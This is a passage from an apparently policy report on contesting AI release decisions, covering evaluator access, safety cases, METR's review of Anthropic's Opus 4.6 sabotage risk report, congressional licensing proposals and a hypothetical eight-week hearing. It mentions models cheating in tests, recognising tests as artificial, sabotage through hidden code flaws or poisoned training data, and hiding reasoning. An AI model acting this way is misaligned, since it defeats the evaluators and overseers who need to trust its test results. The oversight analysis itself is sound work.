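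Evaluators see less than a regulator's staff because the company chooses what to show them. METR's team at Anthropic is the main exception, but even that team can't see the design of the models. Developers do have a reason for caution, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

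Time limits a single test more than money does. One attempt by GPT-6 Astra on AISI's simulated network took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. A tester with three days could afford hundreds of attempts in parallel, but would barely have time to study the results and run a second round. Twenty people working ten hours a day throughout Apollo's three days would have put in 600 hours, about 3 percent of the estimated 18,000 for the NRC's review of a small test reactor, though automated tests let evaluators do more in each hour. By contrast, Apollo's new team of six will have roughly 4,000 hours over its four months.

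Evaluators need money to keep staff between tests. CAISI, the U.S. government's AI testing center, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report. METR, an American nonprofit, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it may be better funded than CAISI. Direct payment by a developer does not necessarily compromise a review, since reactor applicants pay the NRC by the hour. But an AI company can end or decline to renew an evaluator's contract, while a reactor applicant cannot switch to a more agreeable regulator.

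CAISSI is also losing some of its distance from politics. The Associated Press found that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Supporters say this could bring the center more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, which outsiders would struggle to detect because the center has stopped publishing its reports.

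The biggest difference is that no American or British evaluator can block the release of an AI model. The European Commission can remove a model from the market, but normally only after people have started using it. The only testers known to have stopped the release of a frontier model worked for its developer. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that in-house testers can stop a release when their managers listen to them. Boeing's managers could have listened to the company's test pilot in the same way.

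Giving AISI a temporary power to delay the release would not necessarily have burdened OpenAI much. Waiting for the institute's full report on supply-chain attacks would have delayed GPT-6 Astra by 25 days, although the unfinished tests of monitoring might have taken longer.

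## Contesting a developer's safety case for an AI system

An outside tester can show that a model attacked simulated software in 29 percent of runs, but someone still has to argue whether the model should be released, given results like that. British regulators have long required companies in some dangerous industries to put such an argument in writing, as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI developers have started to publish such documents, and METR has criticized several of them in detail.

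### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has a claim, some evidence, and an argument that connects the two. For a pebble-bed reactor, the claim might be that the fuel will hold in its radioactive products during any accident. The evidence might be tests in which the fuel stayed stable up to 1,600 degrees Celsius, and the argument would be that the fuel never gets hotter than that.

At Long Mott, Edwin Lyman challenged the safety argument because he thought the reactor could approach 2,000 degrees. He could instead have challenged the evidence, because the tested particles did not come from the commercial production line, or called the claim too narrow, because it left out the used fuel stored at the site.

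Engineers call a reason to doubt any part of a safety case a defeater. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a safety case that builds on an earlier one from Google DeepMind. The drafters withdrew a step that treated two forms of oversight as equivalent, because they had no evidence for it. They left open the defeater that working with AI agents may change employees' behavior in unforeseeable ways, and noted that more evidence could not settle it. A table like this would give an opponent a useful start, but its drafters choose which doubts to include.

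### METR's criticism of one case

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It examined eight ways sabotage could happen, such as hiding flaws in computer code or poisoning the training data of future models.

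Anthropic also made four general claims: that its training was unlikely to give a model dangerous goals, that its tests had found none in Opus 4.6, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests, and that the model's abilities were too limited to cause ambitious harm under monitoring. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objects to every part of this case.

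| Part | What Anthropic offered | METR's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model's limited abilities make ambitious harm very difficult | Anthropic did not say clearly which abilities sabotage requires, so the claim is hard to test |
| Argument | Dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning (training by reward), which gave little incentive for them | Such goals could also arise in other stages of training |
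| Evidence | None of 16 surveyed employees believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months | Five had first said that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up |

METR mainly objected that, apart from a small survey, Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do, and that such a survey would not reliably catch a dangerous new ability. It treated the wording about the survey as a minor issue.

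METR's other major objection was that the model might recognize the tests as artificial, a problem that also weakened Apollo's results on GPT-6 Astra. In its own tests, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models in quite the same way. If Anthropic's tests had missed similar behavior, they might also have missed worse behavior.

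METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but said its confidence was based partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A panel ruling before release would not have had that evidence.

### What changed after the reviews

METR received the report on February 11 and sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25. Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3, and METR then dropped two of its eight significant issues and six of its 15 minor ones. The objections it dropped were mostly requests for clearer or fuller reasoning. The objection about the model recognizing tests remained, and Anthropic could hardly have run new experiments in six days to answer it.

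METR also asked more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's private answers resolved three issues and reduced a fourth from significant to minor. But in one answer Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had methodological problems, which made METR slightly more suspicious of the other experiments. An objector with only the public report would have wasted effort on points Anthropic could easily answer, and would not have known about the faulty experiment.

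The reviews before and after this one followed a similar pattern. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered two earlier models. Anthropic replied that it largely agreed with its reviewers but did not endorse every concern, and published the report without waiting for consensus. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) again criticizes the use of staff surveys and objects that Anthropic overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before AI could do all of the work. METR expected Anthropic to revise that report too.

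Outside criticism improved the reports, but Anthropic decided which criticisms to act on. Its agreement with METR also let it veto publication of METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report. It did not use the veto, and the only redaction was METR's rewording of one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. This did not severely test the arrangement, because METR accepted the report's conclusion. If METR had rejected it, no neutral decision-maker would have ruled between them.

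### OpenAI's plan for training runs

OpenAI proposed requiring an internal opponent in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026. The company said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI developers would find it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

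According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines would have another member of the team look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team would have to answer. The senior leaders reviewing the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto. Auditors would get enough access to check the case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of a model inside or outside the company.

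The internal dissenter would have far better access than an intervenor at the NRC, and could object while the model was still changing. But she works for the company whose training run she is criticizing, and its executives decide whether she is right. Her incentives are like those of the reviewer who spends a month on a suspected flaw and has little to show for it. OpenAI could strengthen the role by rewarding dissents that later prove correct, or by sending dissents to the outside evaluators who now work in its offices.

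OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI said the new requirements slowed its releases.

### How a safety case can become paperwork

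On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's safety case was meant to find hazards of this kind. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared it with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and the defense company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes his finding that it took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave held QinetiQ partly responsible,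 along with BAE.

Independence is part of the lesson for AI companies. An adviser from another company checked the Nimrod's safety case, but nobody had the job of showing that it was wrong. An opponent with access to the aircraft and a reason to look for fire hazards might have asked what would happen if fuel leaked near the pipe.

Haddon-Cave's warning about past success also applies here, because METR drew some of its confidence in Opus 4.6 from a few weeks of public use. METR was open about this, unlike the Nimrod's assessors, and evidence accumulates quickly when a model is widely used. But a few weeks without incident are weak evidence about a model that might misbehave only when it has a rare opportunity.

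Lord Cullen, a judge who led inquiries into several British disasters, described safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, made a related point when he resigned from the company in the fall of 2026. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that specific rules and new laws were not enough and that the culture of AI companies had to change. A hearing can make the people who signed a safety case explain it to someone who doubts it, but it can't give their company a good culture.

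### Whether an outsider can contest a release

No law in the United States, Britain or the European Union appears to let an outsider demand a hearing on an AI model before its release. California and New York leave enforcement of their AI safety laws to state officials. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the European Commission about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a serious risk. The Commission decides whether to investigate, and neither a complaint nor an alert delays a release.

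Someone who fears a model could also sue, but an American federal court would require her to show a concrete and imminent injury, which is hard to do before the model is available. A state can sue more easily because it can enforce its own laws.

In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by third parties, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI answered that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies. thezvi accepted that the state had made a strong opening argument and that the case faced legal problems, including a free speech defense. The case is the closest an outsider has come to contesting a model, but the product was already on sale. A judge without technical colleagues would have to decide it under laws that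 do not define how safe an AI model should be.

### Licensing proposals in Congress

American senators have proposed some form of government approval for advanced AI several times since 2023, and a House bill takes a different route.

| Proposal | What the government would control | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, September 2023 | Development of advanced general-purpose models, through licenses | A new independent oversight body |
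| Romney and three colleagues' framework, April 2024 | Release of the most capable models, through licenses | A federal body, looking only at biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, September 2025 | Release, by making participation in a testing program compulsory | The Energy Department |
| FRONTIER Act in the House, July 2026 | The assessors, through licenses, and development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Licensed private assessors and the commerce secretary |
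| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | Releases that the government considers unsafe | The commerce secretary and federal courts |

None of these appears to create a hearing for outside objectors like the one in the Atomic Energy Act. The 2023 framework would have let people sue after an AI system harmed them. The 2025 bill relied on government tests and on fines of at least $1 million a day. Both approaches depend on regulators or victims to find the problems.

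The FRONTIER Act would license assessors rather than AI models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organizations to assess developers. Companies would also have to publish information about their models and report safety incidents, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A licensed assessor could examine a developer much more thoroughly than a part-time objector could, but an assessor chosen and paid by the developer may have the same weak incentive as the Nimrod's independent adviser.

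Only the Senate negotiators were discussing a right to contest a decision, and only companies would have it. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that a developer could challenge a blocked release in federal court. Nobody could challenge an approval, so a judge would hear the case against a model only if the government had already blocked its release. The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing some of their own laws on AI risks, which might have closed the route that Florida took.

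None of these plans was law by the fall of 2026. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, but President Trump had suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI.

### No agreed standard to argue from

Opponents of a reactor can cite a regulation that limits its fuel cladding to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, but opponents of an AI model have no comparable number. The November proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear facilities, which the government sorts into hazard categories with required safeguards for each. It calls for federal agencies to publish similar hazard levels for AI within six months.

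Objectors could contest general rules instead of each model, as the citizens' groups did with emergency cooling. METR's reviews suggest two rules that a hearing could consider. METR objected to staff surveys in two reviews, so one rule could settle whether a developer may rely on a survey to show that a model lacks an ability. Another could require developers to measure how often a model suspects it is being tested and how its behavior then changes. Later objectors would only have to show that a developer had broken a rule.

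Rules like these would probably improve safety cases, but they would become outdated sooner than the cooling criteria. The reaction between zirconium and steam does not change, while a method for catching a model that recognizes tests may fail on the next model. The cooling hearing also took 18 months. AI rules would need to expire, perhaps a year after adoption, and someone would have to pay for them to be argued again each time.

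Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes a plan under which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Because the auditors' judgments would have no firm basis and the pressure to continue would be great, he expects them to approve dangerous models, and perhaps to treat some companies better than others.

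If Westover is right about the science, a panel that put the burden of proof on the developer would have to refuse every such model. Some people who want to slow AI down would welcome that, but a government that did not welcome it would look for a lower standard of proof. A contested hearing would at least make the change visible, because the panel would have to explain its ruling to an opponent who could appeal. The pressure to lower the standard would remain, and reactor licensing suggests how strong it can be. In Benson's account, American nuclear regulators never issued a final refusal.

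### Trade secrets and dangerous information

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. A record showing how to get a model to help with a biological weapon would be dangerous, and details of training are valuable to competitors. The usual response is to give selected advocates security clearance and public funding.

METR's work on Opus 4.6 is a small test of how much an outside reviewer needs confidential material. METR read Anthropic's full report, including five passages withheld from the public, four of them to protect intellectual property. Those passages had little influence on its conclusions, and it judged that publishing them would do Anthropic some harm without adding much to public understanding. An advocate would therefore gain less from reading such passages than from the right to ask questions and get answers.

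Clearance also restricts whom advocates can consult. Since 1997 British courts have used security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, in some immigration cases that involve secret evidence. Once a special advocate has seen the evidence, she generally can't discuss the case with the person she represents. Under similar rules, an advocate contesting an AI safety case couldn't ask an outside biologist whether a secret result was alarming, so the cleared team would need its own biologist.

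The cost of the advocates would be moderate. Three people working full time on a case for eight weeks at $300 an hour would cost $288,000. If the government reviewed 30 models a year, this would cost about $8.6 million, nearly as much as the annual budget of the federal AI testing center. Congress could charge developers for it, provided the developers did not choose the advocates. Because the advocates would have no clients to hold them accountable by secret ballot, they would also need a defined duty, such as presenting the best case against each release.

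### Too few independent experts

The 30 cases would take about 16 advocates working all year. Finding even that many independent advocates may be hard, because many people with the right skills work for the developers, and most of the rest work for evaluators that depend on the developers for access. METR, for example, could not easily act as Anthropic's opponent in a hearing while six of its researchers had desks in Anthropic's offices.

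A standing panel would use scarce reviewers better than a new panel for each case, because its members would remember earlier disputes. METR, for example, reviewed both Anthropic's 2025 report and its 2026 report. The 2025 report stated an assumption that no other major AI developer used Anthropic's models on a large scale. This mattered because another company might have weaker safeguards. The 2026 report left the assumption out, and METR asked Anthropic to put it back.

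But a permanent panel may lose its independence. Judges who see the same few companies every month may come to share their assumptions, and advocates may soften their objections if they hope to work for a developer later. Fixed terms and a ban on working for a developer for a year or two after leaving the panel would help, although the ban would also deter some good candidates. The panel should also include people from outside machine learning. An accident investigator or a statistician could have questioned the staff survey just as well as any AI researcher.

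### New models every few weeks

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within about a month of GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi complained that the release cycle had become too fast. If a developer released a model every four weeks and each hearing took eight weeks, the second hearing would begin before the panel had decided the first.

A panel could save time by reviewing only what had changed, as the NRC does when a company repeats an approved reactor design, but it would first have to settle any dispute over whether the new system was similar enough to the old one. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to be very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR reviewed this argument and, after learning privately how the training had changed, thought the differences were too large for Opus 4.5's record to give strong assurance.

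The government could instead limit hearings to models that cross a capability threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical rating for cybersecurity. That would leave only a few cases a year. It would also give developers a reason to rate their models lower, so an outside evaluator would have to confirm the rating.

Westover would slow developers directly by barring companies from using their newest models for AI research for six months. He also concedes that safety cases could pause development for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first. He thinks the United States leads China by several months. An eight-week hearing would use up a small part of that lead, but a hearing for every model would use up more each time.

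### An eight-week hearing

A hypothetical schedule shows what a fast hearing might look like. It assumes that a standing panel and a team of cleared advocates already exist, and that general rules already specify which tests a developer must run.

| Week | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer freezes the model, files its safety case and gives the advocates access |
| 2–3 | The advocates question the developer, run their own tests and file up to three objections by the end of week 3 |
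| 4 | The panel decides which objections to hear, and the developer answers them in writing |
| 5 | Experts from both sides testify for two days |
| 6 | The panel approves the release, refuses it or sets conditions |
| 7–8 | The developer meets any conditions, and the losing side may appeal |

METR drafted its review of the Opus 4.6 report in two weeks, so that is enough time to write serious objections. But METR had a cooperative developer and already knew the subject. The schedule would fail if the developer took a week to answer each question, so the panel would need the power to pause the deadline.

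The eight-week hearing might delay the release by less than eight weeks. If the developer needed five weeks after freezing the model to finish its own tests and safeguards, the hearing would add three. A developer that changed the model after week 1 would have to show that the evidence still applied, or start again.

Such a hearing could test the reasoning in a safety case quite well. In the Opus 4.6 example, the panel could ask the five employees why they changed their survey answers and whether they felt pressured to. It could decide whether Anthropic had ignored other sources of dangerous goals. Anthropic was monitoring about 10 percent of the activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, and METR recommended raising this to nearly 100 percent. The panel could also make that increase a condition of release, which the developer might be able to meet in weeks 7 and 8.

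New experiments would be harder to fit into the schedule. The advocates could repeat an existing test a few hundred times in two weeks, or check whether a model behaves differently when a test looks more realistic. METR also wanted Anthropic to train the model to hide its reasoning, to see how well it could. A developer might finish that experiment in eight weeks if it started before filing, but an objector who first proposed it in week 3 would not see the result before the ruling.

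Testers would probably miss rare failures. If a model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks, testers would need to run about 300,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At $429 each, the cost of one of AISI's attempts on its simulated company network, the testing would come to nearly $130 million. Cheaper tests could allow more runs, but a model that recognized it was being tested might not misbehave. For risks like this, the panel would have to rely on safeguards and monitoring after release, and could require the developer to release the model to a few customers first.

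The hearing would also come too late for harm that begins inside the company, like the attack on Hugging Face. Westover adds that a thief could steal an unreleased model or the methods behind it. An earlier filing would cover these risks better, but the developer would have less evidence to put in it.
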